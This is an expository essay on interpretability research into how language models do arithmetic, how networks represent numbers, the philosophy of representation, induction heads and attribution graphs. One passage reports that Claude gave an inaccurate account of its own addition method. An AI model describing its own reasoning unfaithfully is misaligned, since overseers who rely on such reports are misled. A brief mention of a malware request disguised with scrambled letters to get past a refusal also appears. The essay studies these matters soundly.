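*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. Its attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt, shows two parallel pathways. One estimated the size of the sum. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92. The other found the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for that pair of endings, which led to a feature for sums ending in 5. Only one number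 within five of 92 ends in 5, so together the pathways give 95.

The feature for the pair of endings works like one entry in a memorised addition table. Some intermediate step of this kind is unavoidable, because a unit that received the two last digits separately, summed their influences and became active above a threshold could not pick out sums of 5. If it was active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it would also have to be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, since those two problems together contain the same digits in the same positions and so provide the same total input.

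Claude also used the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 in text without a plus sign. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature was active just before the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. In a table of astronomical measurements, the original feature was active where an observation had started at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes.

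The replacement experiment is better evidence than the graph because it changed Claude itself, while the graph describes a simplified substitute for Claude. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying graph for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### The model's account of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Schools teach this method, but the graph for that answer contained the same features as before and no carrying step. Claude did not need to carry, because the estimate of 92 already included the extra ten from 6 + 9.

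The reply was partly right, since Claude did combine the 6 and the 9. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the error to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate the ones people wrote in its training text, while it adds by whatever method training produced. A researcher who modelled Claude from its own reports, as Newell and Simon modelled human problem-solvers, would have wrongly concluded that it carries the 1.

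### Numbers as positions on circles

"Near 92" and "ends in 5" describe what Claude's features respond to. Other researchers have studied how models represent the numbers themselves and found that each number has a position on several circles at once.

On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n/T. With a period of 10, each step of one is 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. Adding the angles gives 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°, the position of 4. This is the right last digit, but 4, 14 and 24 all share that position. Other periods provide other information:

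| Period | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Sum of the angles | Totals that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0, 2, 4, 6, … |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 4, 9, 14, 19, … |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 4, 14, 24, 34, … |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 14, 114, … |

The circle with period 100 distinguishes 14 from 4, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error could turn 14 into 13 or 15. The circle with period 2 helps distinguish 14 from both, because neighbouring numbers are on opposite sides of it.

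A network has to do more than add two angles, because its activations hold a point's coordinates, which are the cosine and sine of the angle. The coordinates of the sum are:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 6 and 8 on the circle with period 10, the cosines are −0.81 and 0.31 and the sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The first formula gives −0.25 − 0.56 = −0.81 and the second gives −0.18 + 0.77 = 0.59, which are the coordinates of 144°. Each formula multiplies numbers that depend on the first input by numbers that depend on the second. Ordinary units do not multiply their inputs, so they have to approximate these products.

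### From clock arithmetic to language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) trace this idea to studies of one-layer transformers that learned only clock arithmetic. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed that such a network adds by combining angles, which Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named the Clock method. Zhong's group also found networks that used a different method, the Pizza, which starts from half the summed angle and then doubles it. So even tiny networks that learn the same task and represent numbers on the same circles can add in different ways.

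Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for circles in three general-purpose language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They described the state for each number with nine quantities: one that rises steadily with the number, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call the resulting shape a helix, because a point that circles while rising steadily traces one.

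To test the description, researchers gave GPT-J a problem such as a′ + b, replaced the state for a′ with a nine-quantity helix approximation of the state for a, and measured how much the model's score for the answer a + b rose. Inserting the real state for a raised the score by up to 8.3, compared with 7.2 for the helix approximation and 6.1 for an approximation using the nine directions in which the states varied most. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order did not have this effect.

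After the equals sign, GPT-J's activations in the middle layers fitted a helix for the sum. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, brought in the two numbers. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 built the helix for the sum, and later layers turned it into an answer.

This is good evidence about how the model represents the sum, but it doesn't show how the model computes it, because a table of stored answers could also produce a point on a circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the layers use the trigonometric formulas, but they could not isolate that step, and they report that Nanda and colleagues could not either. The helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the states for numbers probably have further structure.

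### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 into February. Earlier work had found that the model also represents the twelve months on a circle, so it could in principle get the answer by going halfway round.

Llama's mistakes had already suggested that it wasn't moving around a ring of months. It was always right when the total was 12 or less, as for three months after June, but was right only 55% of the time when the total was larger. December is no different from any other month on a ring, so a model moving around one should have had no trouble passing the end of the year.

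Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which learns the directions to swap, to find where the model combines the starting month with the number of months. Just before the feed-forward part of layer 18, they could change either one separately, and the answer changed as predicted in more than 90% of tests. Just after it, swapping the starting month mostly stopped working and swapping the result began to work.

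The most convincing experiments copied internal states from one task to another. When Feucht and colleagues copied the state for the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". With copied sums, it gave the right month about as often as it normally did on such questions. They also copied the state for "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem, and Llama answered 14. This worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114.

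The learned mapping probably did not do the task itself, because Feucht and colleagues learned the directions on each task separately and never trained them to turn a question about months into a number. The copied states also distinguished totals of 3 and 15, although both correspond to March. The copied state often produced the correct total even when Llama answered incorrectly. For example, Llama got the month twenty months after October wrong, but the copied state produced the correct total of 30. Many of Llama's errors therefore came from converting the total into a month.

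### Twenty-eight units in layer 18

The feed-forward part of layer 18 has about 14,000 hidden units, or neurons. Feucht and colleagues picked out 28 whose output went largely into the directions that carry the sum. Nearly all the units that met the same standard for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28. Removing them did a lot of damage, while removing all the other units in that part of the layer did much less:

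| Task | Unmodified accuracy | Without the 28 units | With only the 28 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of numbers from 1 to 100 | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Hours, adding up to 24 | 93% | 51% | 81% |
| Months, adding up to 12 | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays, adding up to 7 | 92% | 41% | 90% |

The units fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. A unit in the period-5 group, for example, responds the same way to inputs that differ by 5, and its output moves the vector in a fixed direction on the period-5 circle.

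Each unit in this model computes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by the other. In questions about hours, one unit with period 5 has a first sum that responds to times such as 15:00, where the hour is a multiple of 5. Its second sum responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5, as 6 and 11 do. The unit is therefore strongly active when the question asks for the time six hours after 15:00. Each unit in the group adds a vector with its own direction and a strength that depends on the question. Together these vectors point roughly to the right place on the circle, although no single unit computes the remainder of the total.

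The group with period 2 has only two units. One is active when an even and an odd number make an odd total, and the other when two even numbers make an even total. Together they do roughly what "exclusive or" does in the small binary adder. When Feucht and colleagues removed only these two units, some of the probability moved from the right answer to the neighbouring numbers, which have the wrong parity.

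### Gaps in the account

*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's plain-language article about its research, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". To change the sum by moving points around the circles, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size. They could then usually change a total of 7 to 6, so that Llama answered "June" instead of "July" for four months after March. But the method worked much better for some questions than for others, and largely failed for three months after January.

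Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how later layers turn 14 into February. They probably missed some units with long periods, because keeping only the 28 they found caused errors mainly when both numbers were large. The weekday results are also confusing, because one experiment made sense only if Monday counted as 5, while another worked best if Saturday counted as 0. In plain addition, swapping either number alone just before layer 18 had the predicted effect only slightly more than 60% of the time.

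In a follow-up, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained Llama to place the starting month and the number of months more accurately on their circles, without rewarding it for correct answers. Its accuracy on a harder set of questions, with totals up to 96, rose from 36.3% to 73.3%. Ordinary training on the answers raised it to 71.9%. But when Todd and colleagues copied only the improved positions on the circles into the original model, accuracy rose only to 37.3%.

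So the training must have changed something else that matters. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement. Llama may still use the circles, since its mistakes often occur after it has found the total, and more accurate inputs would not fix a faulty conversion. But improving a state by training does not show what the state does.

### Networks that carry

Some networks use digits and carries. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer only to add five-digit numbers. It had to produce the answer from left to right, so it couldn't start with the units column as a person would. For a digit in the middle of the answer, one attention head added the two digits in that column, ignoring any carry. A second checked whether the next column to the right produced a carry or added up to exactly 9, and a third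 checked for a carry from the column to the right of that one.

This is enough for most problems. But in 445 + 555, the units make 10 and the tens and hundreds each make 9, so the carry from the units has to pass through both. The network was unreliable on such problems, as Quirke and Barez had predicted from its method.

In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) fixed this with a second layer and extra training on rare cases. The new networks sorted each column into one of three classes: a total of 10 or more, which always produces a carry; a total of 9, which produces a carry only if it receives one; and a total of 8 or less, which never does. The networks combined these classes to compute the leading 1 of 44444 + 55556 before producing any other digit. Seven networks, trained with different starting weights and number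 lengths, all learned this method and were right at least 99.9999% of the time.

A symbolic account fits these networks much better than it fits Claude or Llama. They have separate states for the column sums and the carries, and they apply the same steps in each column. They are also tiny and had nothing else to learn. They received each digit as a separate token, whereas Llama receives any number up to 999 as one token, so its input does not separate the columns. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that Gemma-2-9B, which does split numbers into digits, must need further steps to put them together. A finding about how one model adds may therefore depend on how that model divides text into tokens.

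### A collection of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama3-8B, a close relative of the model that Feucht and colleagues studied, does arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Nikankin and colleagues sorted the hidden units that mattered most for arithmetic by the problems that activated them. For 226 − 68, one active unit responded to results between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the scores of all the answers in that range. Other units responded to different properties of the problem, such as an even first number. No unit identified 158, but many units together made it the most likely answer.

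Nikankin and colleagues could classify 91% of the important units in this way. When they removed all the units for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems where it applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and by less on other problems. Removing units from several heuristics that applied to the same problem did much more damage. On problems the model got wrong, the relevant heuristics had a weaker combined push towards the correct answer than on problems it got right, although there were slightly more of them.

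"Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics" concludes that the model it studies neither follows a robust algorithm nor memorises answers. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the categories of heuristics themselves, and that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

Much of this is compatible with the work on circles, although the two seem to contradict each other. A unit that responds to totals ending in 4 can be described alone as a heuristic, or together with the other units of period 10 as part of a circle. Claude's two pathways also fit both accounts, since the last digit is a position on the circle with period 10 and a long period gives the rough size.

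The accounts differ over how organised the units are. A "bag" is an unordered collection, in which each unit only raises the scores of certain answers. The units in Llama's layer 18 are more organised than that. Those with the same period push in directions that combine to give a position on a circle, and later layers use this position for months as well as for sums.

It is harder to decide whether Llama adds angles or uses small tables. On the circle with period 5 there are only 25 pairs of remainders, and a stored table of all 25 would give the same results as the trigonometric formulas. On the circle with period 100 there are 10,000 pairs, so a table is much less plausible. But Feucht and colleagues think they missed some units for the long periods.

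### Where the word "adds" stops being accurate

Together, the 28 units come close to adding in the strict sense, which depends on what their inputs and outputs represent. Swapping activations gave good evidence that, for the question about August, the state before these units represents 8 and 6 and the state after them represents 14. It is therefore reasonable to say that a part of Llama adds, as well as the whole model.

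When the prompt is "6 + 8 =", this part does the same thing as the whole model, which Bechtel thought would be unusual. When the question is about August, the part still adds, even though the question doesn't ask for a sum. Finding that it adds is then a discovery about how the model works, because the model could have moved around the ring of months instead.

At the next level down, "adds" is still roughly accurate for each group of units, which combines two remainders into the remainder of their total, much as each circuit in a chained adder handles one column. The word is wrong for the individual units, which respond to particular combinations of remainders and shift a vector in a particular direction. An explanation of how the group adds has to describe the units in those terms.

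Those terms also predict mistakes that the description "it adds" does not. A procedure that lost a carry would give an answer ten too small. Llama without its two units of period 2 tends towards answers that are off by one. A state copied from a question about months sometimes gives 114 instead of 14, perhaps because totals of months are too small for the model to need the hundreds.

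## What an account of a network's operations must supply

The account of the 28 units in Llama's layer 18 explains more than the bare statement that Llama adds, but it leaves out how later layers turn 14 into February. It is easy to see that the account is incomplete and harder to say what would complete it. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism, together with Bechtel's history of biochemistry, implies a list of requirements. The list is an inference from their work, not one that they drew up themselves:

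1. The kinds of parts that do the work, which may be groups of units or directions instead of single units.
2. A small repertoire of operations, stated in terms that suit the parts and reused across tasks.
3. Limits on which operations are possible.
4. The organisation of the parts: which ones act on which, and in what order.
5. A demonstration that all of this together produces the behaviour, errors included.
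6. Correct predictions of what happens when someone changes an internal state.

The definition covers parts, operations and organisation, and the need to show that they produce the behaviour. The repertoire and the limits come from the history. Biochemists could explain one pathway after another because the same few operations kept recurring and chemistry ruled out most imaginable steps. Removing a carboxyl group, for instance, is a step in both fermentation and the citric acid cycle, through which cells get energy from food.

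Errors matter because two methods that give the same right answers often fail in different places, so Williams and colleagues recommend studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown. Interventions are also needed, since an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs through steps the model doesn't use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a match in outputs behavioural faithfulness. If the intermediate steps match too, they call it explanatory faithfulness, which others call mechanistic faithfulness.

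### What a complete list of weights leaves out

A list of every weight, with the equation for each unit, is the most accurate possible description of a network. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight and activation, even during training. They conclude that the obstacle to a theory is the complexity of networks rather than any difficulty in seeing inside them.

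The list fully meets the last two requirements. Running the equations reproduces every output, right or wrong, and gives the exact result of any intervention. The list also has only a few operations (multiplying, adding and applying a nonlinear function), but these are the same whatever the network is doing.

The list meets the other requirements poorly. Single units are often not working parts. A network with enough units can approximate practically any function, so a researcher can't tell from the equations which intermediate steps to expect. The wiring diagram is complete, but it doesn't show which of the billions of connections matter for "6 + 8 =".

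Even the perfect predictions are of limited use, because the only way to get one is to run the network again. Someone who wanted Llama to answer 15 instead of 14 would have to try one change after another, unless they knew about the two units with period 2, which would give them a good idea where to start.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. For example, one equation and the starting conditions can reproduce a long table of a pendulum's positions. They add that a short description is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand.

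A description of individual units can explain a network satisfactorily. In the small binary adder, six weights and three thresholds are enough because each unit has one identifiable function.

### Watt's governor

None of the six requirements mentions representations, and we can explain how a heart works without them. A network that adds seems different, because whether it adds depends on what its states represent. In the 1990s philosophers used the steam engine as their main example in arguing about whether such explanations need representations.

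Tim van Gelder compared two ways of keeping an engine at a steady speed in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). A computational governor would repeatedly measure the speed, compare it with the target, measure the steam pressure, calculate the necessary change and adjust the steam valve. The governor that James Watt built for his engines has no such sequence of steps. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a metal ball on the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and a linkage partly closes the valve. When the engine slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens.

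Van Gelder argued that this device controls the speed without representing anything, and that minds might work in a similar way. The obvious candidate for a representation is the angle of the arms. Its equation of motion is:

d²θ/dt² = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

Here θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the engine's speed, n is a gearing constant, g is gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is friction. When the arms hold steady, the left side and the friction term are zero, which leaves cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). With arms half a metre long and n = 1, a speed of 5 radians per second gives an angle of 38° and a speed of 6 gives 57°. So above a certain minimum speed, each steady speed has its own angle. But if the engine speeds up from 5 to 6 radians per second, the arms take time to swing up, and until they do, the angle does not match the speed.

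Van Gelder argued from this lag that the angle doesn't even correlate with the speed, except at equilibrium. He also observed that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. His deepest reason for denying that the angle represents the speed was that the two continuously determine each other, a relationship he thought too subtle for one simply to stand for the other.

Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), replied that the arms do represent the speed, whether or not anyone uses the word. The flywheel's speed cannot move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to put information about the speed into a form the valve mechanism could use. Someone who didn't grasp this would not understand why the governor works. Bechtel thought the lag did not count against this, because a representation can be out of date or wrong. He borrowed the philosopher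 Ruth Millikan's example of an instrument for detecting radiation leaks that gives only false alarms, because there is never a leak. Its alarms still represent leaks, because that is how people use them. As for the last argument, he saw no reason why a state could not stand in for something it also affects.

Bechtel seems right about the governor, but his notion of representation is very broad. The float in a toilet cistern also stands in for the water level, so that a valve can shut at the right moment. If this is all that representation requires, we should expect to find representations in a language model.

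He also separated the question of whether a state stands in for something from that of its format. In a conventional program, representations stay in memory until a rule operates on them, while the governor's representation is a stage in a causal process and changes all the time. Van Gelder and his colleague Robert Port had accepted something close to this. They allowed that the states of such systems can represent things but held, much as Smolensky had, that the laws governing those states are about numbers.

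### Weights as colour filters

A representation should help to explain something, and the philosopher William Ramsey argued in 1997 that the representations in connectionist networks do not. *How do Connectionist Networks Compute?* (O'Brien and Opie, 2005) quotes his argument about weights. In a symbolic program, separate rules often govern separate steps, so a programmer can say which rule did what. But a trained network's knowledge is all spread across all its weights, and no weight encodes a particular command. Ramsey concluded that we gain nothing by treating the weights as representations.

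O'Brien and Opie accept part of the complaint. They think the activations of hidden units represent things, but they point out that these activations are the result of processing, so what the activations represent cannot explain how the network arrived at them. The weights explain that, so O'Brien and Opie looked for a sense in which weights are representations.

Their answer is structural resemblance, in which relations among the representing states mirror relations among the things represented. A mercury column represents temperature this way, because differences in its length correspond to differences in temperature. They tested the idea on networks that sort surfaces by colour. Each network had three hidden units and 61 input units, which received the amount of light a surface reflects at wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres.

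The hidden-layer weights of 20 such networks, compared in pairs, had correlations that averaged zero, so networks that did the same job had no obvious resemblance. But networks trained on only red, green and blue surfaces showed a pattern in the 61 weights leading into each hidden unit. In a typical network, one unit's weights, when plotted, had nearly the same shape as the average spectrum of the red surfaces, another's matched green and the third's matched blue.

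Each hidden unit therefore works as a filter that is most active when the input matches the pattern of its weights. Suppose there were only three wavelengths, short, medium and long, and a unit's weights for them were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. A reddish surface that reflects 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 gives a weighted sum of 0.77, while a bluish one that reflects 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.21.

This explains how the network sorts colours, and it answers Ramsey for a network of this size. It is less clear how far the explanation extends. The inputs here are measurements of light, so the weights have something to resemble, but deep inside a language model, a unit's weights apply to the activations of other units. Resemblance is also easy to find. Twelve states in a ring resemble the hours on a clock face as closely as the months of the year, and only the way the network uses them could settle which they represent.

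### Tests for representation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turned such ideas into tests for language models. A state represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information for its task, and if the state can be wrong. The state for 14 in Llama does well on all three tests. The swaps by Feucht and colleagues showed that it carries the total and that Llama uses it, and when the state is copied into a question with a different total, it is wrong about that question's total.

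Information is the easiest of these to measure. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard definition of mutual information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose X is whether a total is odd or even, with both equally likely, so H(X) is 1 bit. If a state Y always indicates the right answer, no uncertainty remains and Y carries 1 bit of information about X. If Y is right 90% of the time for both odd and even totals, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and Y carries 0.53 bits.

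Almost every state in a network carries some information about almost everything, which is why the other tests are necessary. A street map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the printing works, but it doesn't represent the ink for someone who only uses it to find their way. Yetman quotes a later complaint by Ramsey that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". To avoid this, Yetman requires that the system be able to exploit the information, and that the state have a causal role in behaviour that concerns the thing represented and that survives small changes in conditions.

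Yetman does not require the behaviour to succeed. A traveller who always holds the map upside down reliably gets lost but still has a map. This seems right for networks too, since Llama often had the correct total for a question about months and then converted it into the wrong month.

Error is harder to account for than it looks. Suppose a feature is active for totals that end in 5, and occasionally for totals that end in 4. If a state represents whatever activates it, this feature represents "ends in 5 or 4" and is never mistaken, although we would like to say that it sometimes is. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) discusses this difficulty, which Fodor called the disjunction problem. One influential response is that a state represents what it has the function of representing, and that it gets this function from evolution or a history of successful use. Language models did not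 evolve, but *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that functions need not depend on evolution alone. The philosopher Nicholas Shea likewise counts learning, along with natural selection, among the processes that can produce representations.

Training could plausibly give a network's states their functions, because it keeps the weights that reduced errors. But those are errors in predicting text, so a state's function might be to track which words are likely, not the things the words are about. Yetman leaves that question open and argues only that some of a language model's behaviour depends on representations of something, not just on stored answers.

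An account of a network's operations need not mention representations to predict the next activation, because the numerical values are enough. But it must mention them to explain why the same 28 units give good answers to questions about months, hours and plain sums: the states going into the units stand for two numbers, and the state coming out stands for their total. Yetman makes the same point with Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. An explanation in terms of nerves and muscles would be different every time, while one that mentions the squirrel's goal and its sense of the layout covers all the cases.

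### Induction heads

One of the earliest explanations of a transformer's operations comes fairly close to meeting the six requirements, though only for a small piece of behaviour. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues described induction heads, which they found in transformers with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. These heads continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, so that after "A B … A" the model predicts B.

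Suppose a network reads the text "Priya Nair phoned. Later Priya", with each word and the full stop as one token. In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the previous position and adds information about the word there, so the vector for "Nair" contains a mark for "preceded by Priya". In the second layer, a head at the second "Priya" searches the earlier positions for that mark, finds it at "Nair", and copies "Nair" into the prediction.

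The search uses the ordinary attention calculation, in which a position j with score sⱼ receives the proportion e^(sⱼ)/Σₖ e^(sₖ) of the attention. If "Nair" scores 5 and the other five positions score 0, "Nair" receives 148/(148 + 5), or about 97%. "Copies" is slightly inaccurate because the head adds a mixture from all six positions, although almost all of it comes from "Nair".

The procedure works for any two words, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic relied on this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), where they identified such heads by giving models repeated sequences of random tokens. They also found that removing the heads made small models much worse at using earlier text to predict later text. Their evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

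| Requirement | How well the account meets it |
|---|---|
| Kinds of parts | Well: two attention heads, and the mark that one leaves for the other |
| Repertoire of operations | Partly: marking a word with its predecessor, and matching and copying, both of which work for any words |
| Limits | Well: it explains why one ordinary attention layer is not enough |
| Organisation | Well: the second head reads what the first one wrote |
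| Behaviour, errors included | Partly: it predicts some mistakes, but other components also affect the output |
| Interventions | Well in small models, less well in large ones |

A transformer with one attention layer cannot use this method, because the second head can only find information that an earlier layer has added. Olsson and colleagues checked this by changing the design so that each position automatically included information from the one before it when later positions searched it. Models with one layer could then learn to do the same thing.

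The account also predicts when copying should fail. If a text mentions Priya Nair and then Priya Shah, a third "Priya" has two earlier matches, and each should get about half the attention. The two heads would then support both surnames about equally, even if the story had made clear which Priya was meant. A full language model has other components that use the story, so it may well still produce the right surname.

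Treating the mark as a representation helps explain why the second head finds the word that came after "Priya" and not the one before it. Describing the mark only as a direction in one vector that produces a high score with a direction in another would give the same predictions, but it would not explain this. The mark could also be wrong. If a researcher moved it from "Nair" to "phoned", the second head should copy "phoned".

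Later work has found induction heads less important than first suggested, without overturning the explanation. Olsson and colleagues had suggested that they might account for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared twelve language models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) and found that this ability depends mainly on other heads, especially in larger models. These heads encode the task as a whole, and many of them were induction heads earlier in training. The symbolic induction heads that Yang and colleagues found in Llama3-70B seem to be related but more abstract, since they predict which role comes next instead of which word.

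### Disagreement over the word "mechanistic"

Researchers mostly agree that a mechanistic description should identify causes inside the network and be tested through interventions. They agree much less on what else "mechanistic" implies. Williams and colleagues apply "mechanistic interpretability" to any search for a network's mechanisms, including older work on language and vision, but note that some people use it as the name of a particular research community.

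Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter definition, an explanation must be about the model itself, refer to things that exist in it, trace causes step by step, and be open to refutation. They measure explanatory faithfulness by how closely the activations that an explanation implies match the model's own at each layer. The complete list of weights would score perfectly on this measure, so the measure has to be combined with their other requirement, that an explanation compress what it explains in a way that helps people understand it.

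They also describe the ideal explanation of a network as a set of computations over learned representations, so on their view any complete account must include representations. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition neither requires nor excludes them. Williams and colleagues observe that most researchers in the field assume that a network's basic components are features, which are representations, but they describe this as a working assumption.

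Simon and colleagues' "learning mechanics" would be a mathematical theory of training that predicts averages and totals, such as how a model's error falls as the model grows. They compare it to physics, and mechanistic interpretability to biology. Bechtel drew much the same contrast in 1998 between explaining something by a law and explaining it by its parts. The gas law gives a gas's temperature from its pressure and volume without mentioning molecules. A law of training could be equally accurate without identifying any part of the network that performs addition.

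The term "representation" is also unsettled. Shea acknowledges that there is no strong consensus about what representation is. *Commentary on Favela and Machery* discusses a survey in which neuroscientists and psychologists were more willing to say that brain activity "is about" a stimulus than that it "represents" one.

None of these definitions of a mechanistic description requires a set of operations that recurs across tasks, or limits on which operations are possible. A researcher could satisfy any of them with a separate explanation for each behaviour, even if the explanations had no operations in common.

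## Extracting operations from trained networks

Researchers found induction heads, and the 28 units that perform addition in Llama, by studying one behaviour at a time. Two newer approaches try to break a whole network into working parts without first choosing a behaviour to explain. One trains a simpler function to stand in for the network's layers and studies how the parts of that function influence each other. The other splits the original network's weights into pieces.

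### From transcoders to attribution graphs

The graph of Claude adding 36 and 59 came from a stand-in of this kind. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one. They start from a transcoder, the sparse function that learns to reproduce what a feed-forward layer computes. In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. The reconstructed output of layer l is:

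ŷˡ = Σₖ Dᵏˡaᵏ, for all layers k up to and including l

Here aᵏ is the list of feature activations at layer k, and Dᵏˡ contains the vectors that those features add at layer l. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for an 18-layer test model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Replacing every feed-forward layer with the transcoder gives a replacement model that can run by itself. The 18-layer model's replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. Errors also build up, since each layer works from the slightly wrong output of the layers before it.

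A replacement that is wrong half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They calculate the transcoder's error at every layer and position and add it back as a fixed term. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much each head attends to each position. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

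With the attention patterns fixed, the influence of one feature on another is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by the total weight of the direct routes between them. A feature with activation 4 and a total weight of 0.5 to a later feature contributes 2. If the only other contribution is −0.5, the later feature receives 1.5 in total and becomes active if this exceeds its threshold. An attribution graph shows these influences as arrows between features, and also includes the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs.

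The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Removing the nodes with the least influence on the output typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

In one example, the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has a route from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for producing that word's first letter in the right position. When the researchers reversed the features for one of these words in the original model, the features for its letter weakened. "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

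### What the graphs leave out

Copying the attention patterns means a graph shows which information moved between positions but not why it moved. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally", and the graph has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the output. The graph leaves out the whole procedure of an induction head, which finds "Sally" because it came after the earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to the "B" in the question but didn't show how Claude knew 1945 was correct.

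In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues later developed a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features, and added this information to the graphs.

The error terms are a separate gap, because nothing in the graph explains where they come from. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt entirely through features. A more lenient score, which gives credit for partly explained steps, was 80%. In another case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled letters, and almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why Claude refused.

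The graphs also include only active features, but it can matter that a feature was suppressed. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Claude made up an answer, a researcher may need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph omits them by default.

### The same output by different steps

A replacement model can match the original model's outputs without following the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from their own work, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a chain of Copenhagen features that activate one another and also activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain of mutual reinforcement. The cross-layer transcoder collapses the Copenhagen chain into features in layer 1 that write directly to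 all later layers. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the original model does build up the signal step by step, the simpler graph misrepresents its causal structure.

The error terms guarantee the right output on the prompt, so that output is not evidence of mechanistic faithfulness. The researchers therefore tested the graphs by removing features from the original model and measuring the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influences calculated from the graphs was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical.

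They also made the same change in the corrected replacement and in the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in the activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The discrepancies grew with every further layer, and predictions of the size of the effects eventually failed badly, especially with larger transcoders. An arrow between neighbouring layers is therefore much more trustworthy than a path through many layers.

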